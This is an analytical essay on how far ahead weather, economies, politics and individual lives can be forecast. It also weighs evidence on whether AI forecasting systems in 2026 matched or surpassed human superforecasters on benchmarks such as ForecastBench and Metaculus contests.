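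Kosoy replied that one universal computer can be vastly more efficient than another. Similarly, two learning methods may eventually reach the same conclusions but need very different amounts of data. For a general or a chief executive with a deadline, this difference could decide the outcome. Universality concerns what a system could eventually work out, so it does little to show that people already predict about as well as any system could.

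A defender of the essay could instead argue that humans out-plan other animals largely by using regularities that chaos leaves intact, such as the seasons, the life cycles of plants and the strength of materials. On this view, the first species to work out the calendar gains an enormous advantage, but if it has since found nearly all the other regularities, the next intelligence to arrive will gain much less.

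This answers the objection, but it assumes that humans have already found most of what is predictable. Chaos theory doesn't support that assumption, and history gives some reason to doubt it. By Barak and Edelman's own rough figure, the scientific revolution led to a 10,000-fold increase in economic output, "all with the same brains used by our hunter-gatherer ancestors". A scholar in 1500 who thought that people had found every useful regularity would have been badly wrong. Anyone who makes the same claim today has to explain how it fits with the progress people still expect to make. The best reply is probably that most of the progress since 1500 came from science and engineering. It is much less clear that rulers have become better at predicting how their wars will turn out.

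### Are humans already near the limit?

Most of these objections lead to the same disagreement about how close people already are to the best possible performance. One commenter restated Barak and Edelman's claim as "Humans are close to literal optimal performance on long term strategic tasks", but admitted that this might be stronger than what they meant. Elsewhere in the comments, Barak claimed only that an AI chief executive would not dominate a human one the way a chess program dominates a human player. That allows for a moderate advantage. But Barak and Edelman also argue that a long-term AI would not have a significant advantage over people who use short-term AI, which requires the remaining advantage in planning to be small.

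The commenter thought the stronger claim was clearly false because people read so slowly. Even Jeff Bezos, when he ran Amazon, could read perhaps 1,000 pages of company reports in a day, and those would be summaries written by other people. An AI running Amazon could take in the raw data, which the commenter estimated at about 30 million times as much information per day.

The horizon formula can be used to estimate roughly how much this would help in a chaotic system. The error in an average of independent measurements shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so thirty million times as much data would make the starting error about 5,500 times smaller. The forecast would then stay useful for about twelve more doublings of the error, which is about three months if errors double every week and twelve years if they double every year. The commenter mostly had more immediate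 benefits in mind, such as better advertising and pricing, which Barak and Edelman would expect short-term AI to provide.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the claim about human limits most explicitly, for political forecasting and for persuasion. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote a detailed reply, part of which defends the idea of superintelligence itself. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can define intelligence well across species or measure it on a single scale. The AI Futures Project cites *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 parody that uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. It may be unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. This is a good answer where the difference in ability is very large, but it doesn't settle how large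 the difference could become in forecasting.

The AI Futures Project argues that there is no single human level of forecasting ability. The best forecaster in a village of 100 people would lose to the best in a city of a million, who would lose to the best in the world. The apparent ceiling has also moved over time. The Project suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor would have placed it at the level of professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters without special tools in 2020. It adds that evolution did not select people for their Brier scores, so there is no particular reason to expect that they reached the best score possible.

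These are good reasons to doubt that the best human teams are exactly at the limit, but Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that they are essentially near it. One would also expect a series of broken records on the way to a ceiling. Sprinters, for example, keep breaking records by smaller and smaller amounts. The important thing is the size of the improvements, and the AI Futures Project concedes that the remaining room in forecasting "may not be very much".

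The argument from evolution has a similar weakness. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, though evolution never selected for it, because the game is so easy. AI Impacts contrasts tic-tac-toe with chess, where machines showed that people were far from the limit, and with pinball, where the limit on planning is low for everyone. People could be close to the limit in politics simply because politics resembles pinball.

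In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander tries to estimate how much room is left. He uses a scale on which professional superforecasters score about 35 and a perfect forecaster would score 100, and makes three guesses by analogy:

- If AI improves on the best humans by as much as prediction markets improved on simple statistical models in a 2010 study, it will reach 56.
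- If it improves on them by as much as Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, improved on ordinary superforecasters, it will reach 65.
- If human forecasters are as far from perfect play as human chess champions are, it could reach 85.

Suppose a prediction market gives a 50% chance to something that will happen. Alexander estimates that these three forecasters would, on average, give it 54%, 56% and 62%. He puts the odds at about 70–30 that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters rather than level off near them.

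Alexander doesn't present these figures as a proof, and they can't settle the dispute, because each one relies on an improvement whose size comes from somewhere else. Chess is an especially doubtful guide because it involves no randomness. A perfect player would never make a mistake, but a perfect forecaster would still be wrong about half of all coin tosses.

The main evidence on the other side is the 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote, which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for box-office takings. Reeves thinks there may be little left to predict beyond what such models capture. Alexander replies that sports leagues try to keep their contests uncertain, for example by capping team salaries. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than the score from always answering 50%. On the forecasting platform Metaculus,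 professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13 on the questions Alexander compared, most of which concern geopolitics. Politics is evidently more predictable than sport, so a limit on predicting sport may not apply to politics.

### What would count as evidence?

If people are close to the limit of prediction, AI forecasters of very different designs should level off at roughly the same score, and more data and computing power should stop helping. The Forecasting Research Institute judged in July 2026 that the best systems had matched superforecasters. That is too recent to show whether they will stay at that level.

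A plateau could also be misleading. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices that researchers showed it. A system that copies the market will level off at the market's accuracy, even if better forecasts are possible. Good Judgment sells human superforecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but the concern is reasonable.

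Combining forecasts is a better test. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025), from Bridgewater AIA Labs, describes an AI system that did worse than the consensus of busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the consensus did better than the consensus alone. If the market prices had already been the best possible forecasts from the information available to both, adding the system's forecasts could not have improved them on average. The prices evidently didn't reflect all the predictable structure, though the result doesn't show how much more remains.

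Disagreement among experts also shows the minimum amount by which individual forecasters could improve. Suppose two superforecasters have the same information, and one says 60% while the other says 80%. Whatever the true chance is, their expected Brier scores are on average at least 0.01 worse than the best possible. Averaging the two forecasts removes that part of the error, which helps to explain why teams do well. Disagreement between individuals therefore doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose claim is mainly about teams. Agreement wouldn't prove them right either, since everyone could be making the same mistake.

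Evidence about long-term strategy is much scarcer. In a comment under his essay with Barak, Edelman wrote that it seems very difficult to find good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning in complex systems, and he called this "a major source of my uncertainty about whether our thesis is true".

The most direct test of their claim would be to give AI systems questions about events several years ahead, on which the best human teams do no better than the baseline. If the systems beat the baseline, the limit is only a human one, and people are the weaker forecasters. If much more capable systems kept failing to beat it, even with all the data they could get, it would become more likely that nothing more can be predicted.

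## How far ahead have the weather, the economy and politics been forecast?

Weather forecasters have by far the best record to learn from. Every day they forecast the weather from a few hours to several weeks ahead, and they soon find out how wrong they were. Economists get four growth figures a year for each country, and some political forecasters have waited 25 years to find out whether they were right. We therefore know much more about how far ahead the weather can be forecast than about how far ahead politics can.

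### Weather

Meteorologists usually judge a weather forecast against the average for the place and time of year. They correlate the forecast departures from that average with the actual ones, and commonly call a forecast useful while the correlation stays above 0.6. Forecasts have gained about one day of useful range per decade since the 1980s, so a six-day forecast today is about as accurate as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. By 2019, according to Penn State, reliable forecasts for the middle latitudes reached nine to ten days ahead.

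Estimates of how far ahead the weather could ever be forecast have changed much less. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week figure to 1966, when Jule Charney and his colleagues found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) also found a limit of about two weeks, using far more detailed models with grid cells 9 km and 3 km wide. In other simulations, the limit was about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts may preserve some skill for about 23 days.

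Forecasters could gain at most five more days before reaching the limit, and only with a nearly perfect model and starting errors about a tenth of today's, according to the *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020), which answers two critics of Zhang's method. At a gain of one day per decade, that would take half a century. A superintelligence could presumably build the better model sooner, but it would also need better measurements to reduce the starting errors.

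### What AI weather models added

AI weather models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of fluid motion. Developers train a neural network on about 40 years of reconstructed weather to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours later, then feed each prediction back in to forecast further ahead. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) note in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that such models have beaten the best physics-based models at forecasts up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

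AI weather models have so far improved forecasts within the existing range and made them with less computing power, but they have not extended the range much. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that forecasts from Pangu-Weather, a well-known AI model, stay useful for 9.3 days. Penn State reported about the same range for 2019, though the two figures may come from different tests.

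Even this much accuracy surprised many researchers. By one earlier estimate, learning to forecast the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day that closely resembled today and expect the same weather to follow. Weather has so many variables that a close match almost never turns up, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. A neural network instead learns a general rule for how weather changes, and can apply to one region what it learned from similar events in another. It needed only 40 years of data. The estimate applied to only one method, so we should be careful about inferring from theory that a forecasting problem is hopeless. But the new method's forecasts began to fail at about the same horizon as the old one's.

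AI models also seem to lack the mechanism behind Lorenz's limit, the fast early growth of tiny errors that detailed physics-based models show. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig ran an AI model several times from almost identical starting states and found the differences grew only slowly. They later tested more models for *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2026), and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no sign of a fundamental limit, while in others the errors grew fast at first, but only because of numerical noise.

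Chen and colleagues tested four newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts instead of a single one. Each model made 50 forecasts for the same five days in the summer of 2021. The spread among the forecasts grew realistically over distances of thousands of kilometres, but the models poorly reproduced its fast early growth at small scales. This weakness does little harm to everyday forecasts, because errors in today's measurements are large enough to hide the effect of much smaller ones.

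Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the fast error growth is missing because the training data leave out small, fast motions. Pangu-Weather has versions that predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. When they ran the hourly version continuously, small errors grew much more like they do in a physics-based model, but the forecasts stayed useful for only two days. That may be partly because the hourly version feeds its own output back 24 times as often as the 24-hour version. A toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones gave clearer evidence. Networks given only the slow variables missed the fast error growth even with the shortest time steps, while networks given all the variables reproduced something like it.

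If this explanation is right, AI models predict large weather systems well partly because they leave out details that would make the forecast worse. They learn the average effect of clouds on a storm without tracking each cloud. This would support Kosoy's argument that a planner can work with slow processes without predicting all the fast ones.

### Could the real limit be 30 days?

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model. They ran it from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each forecast with what actually happened, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in weather measurements, yet they cut the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. When they tuned the starting state to fit 32 days of weather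 in a smaller set of 61 cases, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method needs data on the weather it is predicting. Vonich and Hakim argued that the experiment still shows that good enough starting states exist, so the large-scale atmosphere must be predictable for at least that long. But a starting state contains millions of numbers, and by adjusting them the method could compensate for faults in GraphCast, or fit that month's weather, without finding the true state of the atmosphere.

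They tested this by giving the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather. A more accurate picture of the atmosphere should help any good model, but Pangu-Weather's error fell by only 21% at day four, when it improved most, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted data.

*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) weakened the case further. This time, Vonich and Hakim left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day period. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 10.8 million in the starting state, also reduced the ten-day error by 86%. One with only 1,536 numbers reduced it by 71%. Because either kind of correction works, we can't tell from the original experiment how much of the error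 came from the starting state. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result reveals a longer limit.

Some of the improvement was probably real. When the researchers accepted only changes to the starting state that helped both models, GraphCast's average improvement over ten days fell from 79% to 31%, but Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. Better observations might therefore improve forecasts noticeably. The limit may also be longer than two weeks, but these experiments do not establish that it is 30 days.

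### The economy

Economic forecasters lose their advantage over the baseline within about a year. They can usually beat it one quarter ahead, largely because they already have monthly figures on jobs, sales and production. *How Far Can We Forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2021) found that professional forecasts of the main economic variables are hardly informative beyond two to four quarters. Someone who assumes that growth will equal its long-run average can expect to forecast it two years ahead about as well as a professional.

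Inflation has a different baseline, since it tends to stay near its recent level. In 2001 the economists Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian tested the rule that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the last. From the mid-1980s onwards, neither standard economic models nor the Federal Reserve's staff had forecast US inflation more accurately than this rule. Inflation was unusually steady in those years, which favours a forecast of no change. When inflation jumped in 2021, the rule failed badly, but so did most professional forecasters.

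It is hard to tell how much of this limit is due to noise. Statistical offices revise their growth figures for years, so forecasters do not know the exact current state of the economy. In most countries economists also have no more than about ten recessions to learn from, and their models may be poor.

Policy can also make forecasts look worse than they are. A central bank that expects inflation to exceed its target raises interest rates to prevent this. If the bank did this perfectly, inflation would miss the target only because of events nobody could foresee. No forecaster could then do better than always predicting the target, even though the bank was using its forecasts well. A poor forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that better forecasts would be useless to policymakers.

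### Politics

In the 1980s and 1990s, Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts to give probabilities for political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. The experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. They also had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of past frequencies on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Tetlock did not find, as people often say, that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Forecasts were less accurate for events further ahead, but how quickly accuracy fell depended on the region, the period and the subject.

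Tetlock advises forecasters to skip questions that are either "clocklike" (too easy) or "cloudlike" (hopeless). Few people had tested whether every political question about the distant future is cloudlike, partly because old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, found when it reviewed them.

Tetlock had also asked a few forecasters about events 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last outcomes became known in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988, 13 people had estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, another 34 did the same for a similar list and also estimated the likelihood of 40 border changes and secessions. The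 researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

The table gives Brier scores averaged over all three horizons. The last column gives the score from always forecasting the average frequency of such events, a figure nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
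| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Both groups beat the baseline on both subjects, but specialist knowledge helped only with nuclear weapons. Errors also grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. By 25 years, the Brier score for borders was about 0.15, slightly better than the 0.17 from always answering 23%, the share of those changes that happened.

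These results are evidence against the idea that political forecasts fail at one particular horizon. Nuclear programmes take decades and depend on things an expert can observe, such as reactors and hostile neighbours, whereas a border can change after a sudden war. The borders result fits Barak and Edelman's claim that expertise loses its value at long horizons, but the nuclear result doesn't, because the specialists kept their advantage even at 25 years.

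However, the test was small and fairly easy. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and the lists also included unlikely candidates such as Sweden and Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history. A forecaster could score well largely by recognizing which countries would stay as they were, and that may be of limited use to someone planning to outmanoeuvre them.

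The study also shows that these forecasters had not reached the limit of what can be predicted. They spent only about a minute on each country, and averaging their answers improved accuracy most for the 25-year forecasts. Averaging adds no new facts, so much of the individual error must have come from inconsistent judgement.

They also handled long periods badly. If a country has a 10% chance of going nuclear in each five-year period, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave long-range figures lower than this formula implies. A more careful forecaster would avoid that mistake but might not score better, because the forecasts for nuclear weapons were already too high on average.

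### Individual lives

The Fragile Families Challenge also tested whether better methods would help. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), who ran it, report that 160 teams used the same 12,942 variables to predict six outcomes at age 15, including material hardship, school grades, eviction and a parent losing a job. The best scores on R², the 0-to-1 scale described earlier, were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

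The organizers also built a simple model that used only four variables, such as the mother's education, and it did almost as well as the best entries. The size of the error depended much more on the family than on the method. When so many different methods fail on the same families, the likely cause is something that none of them could detect in the data. The later interviews with Charles and other families support this explanation.

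Better analysis of the same survey would therefore probably not have helped much. But all the teams trained on the same small set of cases, so they may have shared a weakness that a much larger survey would remove.

### Progress in AI

Many recent forecasts of AI progress fell well short of the limit of prediction. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts about AI with what had happened, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He reports that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

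Many of the misses were large. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, yet AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, and it appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem too.

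Most of these forecasts were too low, whereas noise usually makes some too high and others too low. Todd attributes his errors partly to being unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and partly to misreading the trend. He says a rise from 2% to 4% on a test represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Another forecaster could have avoided the second mistake with the information available at the time. These errors show that a good record in geopolitics need not carry over to a new field. They do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose claim was about geopolitical forecasts.

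Todd's comparison covers only one short period, and all the questions depended on the same trend. If progress had slowed, the same company leaders might have looked like the worst forecasters. Some people did expect faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%.

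Forecasters did much better on the economy as a whole. Most, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

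## Do AI systems forecast world events better than the best humans?

During 2026, the best AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters on questions about the next few weeks or months, and neither has taken a clear lead since. Forecasting contests between them are the most direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that trained humans are close to the limit of how accurately such events can be predicted.

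AI systems caught up quickly after a poor start. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on testing AI forecasters, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 entered a live tournament in 2023 and did not do significantly better than someone who answers 50% to every question.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs a test called ForecastBench. About every two weeks, it gives AI systems a new set of 500 questions about events that have not happened yet, so no system can have learned the answers in training.

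Half of the questions are dataset questions, which a program writes from regularly updated statistics such as share prices, economic indicators and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Many of these concern one-off events, such as whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia. For each market question, forecasters also see the probability that the site's users gave it ten days before forecasts are due, which on a betting site is the market price.

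The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions in some ways a better test of human-like skill than dataset questions. Dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before, which computers do very well.

Forecasters who took part at different times answered different questions, so the institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Suppose the market gave 70% to an event that happened, and a forecaster gave 80%. The market's Brier score is 0.09 and the forecaster's is 0.04, so the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.05. An adjusted score below zero means the forecaster beat the market. The institute then converts the results to an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

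The institute's human baseline is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. In the original comparison, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the general public 0.121 and the best AI models 0.122.

### The July 2026 result

By October 2025 the superforecasters' lead over the best AI model had shrunk to 0.017. AI had improved by 0.015 over the previous year, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected from that rate that AI would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, though the date could be as early as January 2026 or as late as November 2027.

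In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably done so already. The best, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. The institute compared Cassi's system with the superforecasters and got a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. The data show no statistically significant difference between any of these systems and the superforecasters, but that doesn't prove they are equally good.

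Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. AI had already matched them on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions.

The economics writer Tim Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives overall index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. Language models with no special tuning scored just over 61. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that did not. Superforecasters and the best AI systems are both far from perfect foresight, but nobody knows how much of their remaining error could be eliminated.

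The institute cautioned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve. The margins of error also overlap so much that the results fit a tie better than an AI lead. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not seem to have published the results by early December.

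Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster had already matched the superforecasters in 2025, though the evidence for this is weaker. It scored 0.108 against their 0.111 on two rounds of ForecastBench whose outcomes were already known. In such a test, a system that searches the web may find articles written after the event, and Bridgewater found such leaks in 1.65% of the system's search results. Bridgewater also ran a live test on 64 markets, but these were too few to show whether the system was more or less accurate than the market consensus.

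### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids some of ForecastBench's problems, because humans and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time. A team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on Metaculus, competes against a team of the ten AI bots that did best on a separate set of questions. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

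The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and h is the probability the humans gave it. Zero means a draw, and a negative score means the humans did better. If the humans gave 60% to an event that occurred, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 59%.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
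|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The spring figures come from *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), and the summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The summer interval is an estimate based on the reported p-value of 0.935.

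The professional forecasters narrowly beat the bots in both 2026 seasons, but the margins were far too small to rule out luck. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, though many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The professionals also had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had only the last hour and a half and could not see what the professionals had said.

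Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Adding more bots to the team did not help either. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, probably because many of them were weak.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season. An AI system from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, behind two humans. On 20 August, a bot was leading the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but has since changed his mind. Luck plays a large part over fifty questions, so these rankings are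 weaker evidence than the team contests.

### Is the comparison fair to the humans?

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with people who answered once, two years ago. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. In practice they discuss questions in teams, and the research that first identified superforecasters found that teams beat individuals.

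These are serious objections to ForecastBench, but they do not apply to the Metaculus contests, where the humans were a team of current professionals who could talk to each other and the result was still close to a draw. In July, Good Judgment cited these contests as evidence that humans lead "by a large margin". Humans did lead by that much in the four contests held in 2024 and 2025, but not in the two held in 2026.

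A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* thought that ForecastBench was unfair to AI because it compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. This objection matters less now that the leading systems also combine several models.

Good Judgment also complains about the questions. Its examples of market questions include whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can largely answer these from sports and climate databases, so they test much the same skills as dataset questions. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster adds that if the institute keeps testing many systems every two weeks, one of them will eventually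 beat the human score by chance. That is a reason to be careful about Cassi's first place, but it is less of a problem for the Metaculus contests, which choose the bots by their results on other questions.

### Are the systems copying the market?

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data and code, calculated that on 11 August 2026, a forecaster who just submitted the market price they had been shown would have scored 70.9 on market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so both seem to have added something to the market price. But three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than copying the price would have.

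The simple models that the institute itself runs for comparison scored 68.1 with the price. Without it they scored 51.5, hardly better than always answering 50%. The human forecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them when explaining their forecasts.

Dominus also tested 527 forecasters individually and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on the Brier scale (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). With so many tests, luck alone could produce a couple of results like these, and neither remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi,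 which the institute singled out for its high position on the same leaderboard.

Dominus describes the market forecast as the price forecasters were shown, but ForecastBench scores them against the price on the day their forecasts were due. This also makes the test harder, because that price was ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084.

The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. Good Judgment reports that the system did as well as the market but no better, and that, according to its explanations, it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters had beaten the market. In September 2025 they were certain of a rate cut, while the market gave it a probability in the low 90s. That advantage is very small, since a forecaster who gives 92% to something that happens has a Brier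 score of only 0.006, where 0 is perfect.

Copying probably explains why many mediocre systems come close to the best humans on ForecastBench, but it can't easily explain the draw at Metaculus. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, and the humans could presumably also look up any prices on other sites.

### Does the gap depend on the horizon?

If Barak and Edelman are right about the sweet spot, a better forecaster's lead should first grow and then shrink as the forecast horizon lengthens. Apparently no published study has tested this by comparing AI and human accuracy at different horizons. Good Judgment noted in early 2026 that most of the ForecastBench questions with known outcomes were short-range. In Metaculus's spring contest, every question resolved by the end of May, less than five months after the contest began.

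Better data on how accuracy varies with horizon may be on the way. On ForecastBench, forecasters submit up to eight forecasts for each dataset question, each for a different date, so the institute could compare accuracy at several horizons on the same subject. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists political forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, which readers can sort by horizon, but Bright Line Watch has not yet published accuracy scores for them.

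A test of the sweet spot needs forecasters who differ in ability, because two equally good forecasters should score the same at every horizon, wherever the limit of prediction lies. The older contests, which the humans clearly won, might therefore be more useful than the recent ones. A smaller human lead over the bots on the longest questions would fit Barak and Edelman's argument, but only if both sides' accuracy had also fallen to the baseline. If both were still well ahead of the baseline, the lead must have shrunk for some other reason.

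The contests also leave out conditional questions, which matter greatly for strategy because a planner needs to know what would happen if it took a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

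Conditional forecasts are hard to score, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. To get around this, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building a civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again to see what the decision caused. The real world is much harder to predict than Freeciv, but the game may still show whether AI systems are especially weak at conditional forecasting.

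### A ceiling or a crossing?

AI may have matched the best human forecasters because both have reached the limit of what anyone can predict from the available information. It may also still be improving, with 2026 happening to be the year it passes them. Results from a single year would look the same in either case.

The latest season of Metaculus results is too imprecise to show whether the bots have reached a ceiling. They gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, then only one point by summer. But the margins of error are so wide that the true change from spring to summer could be anything from a loss of about six points to a gain of about eight.

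One sign that neither side has reached the limit is that the two teams at Metaculus often disagreed. The spring interval implies that the score on a single question typically differed from the average by about 18 points, which is like one team saying 60% and the other 50%. Some of this probably comes from numerical questions, where scores can vary more, and from differences in what each team had read. Even if both teams had the same information, a disagreement of that size would prove only that the Brier score could improve by an average of 0.0025.

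De Neufville points to faults in AI forecasters that their developers could probably fix. Some can't read web pages that people read easily, some make mistakes with probability, and some are too confident. He thinks these systems are not close to as good as they could get. Their main advantage is that they can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Research this thorough should keep improving forecasts as long as useful information goes unread.

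AI forecasters also tend to underestimate AI progress, as humans do. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it then solved one. Human and AI forecasters can therefore agree closely while both fall well short of the limit of possible accuracy.

Several results would help to separate a ceiling from a crossing:

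- **AI scores over the next year or two.** If they keep rising on questions that strong human teams also answer, the human level was not the limit. If they stay flat while AI gets much better at mathematics and programming, a ceiling becomes much more likely.
- **The new superforecaster round.** It would remove the need to extrapolate from 2024, though it will say less about the limit if the superforecasters again work alone.
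- **Combined forecasts.** Metaculus could average the human and AI teams' forecasts and see whether the result clearly beats both, much as Bridgewater did with its system and market prices.

### Has Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction held up?

"AI as Normal Technology" predicted in April 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, and no contest has shown otherwise so far. But the prediction was hardly at risk until 2026, because it can't be seriously tested until AI reaches the human level, and professional forecasters were beating bots by nearly 20 points when the paper was published.

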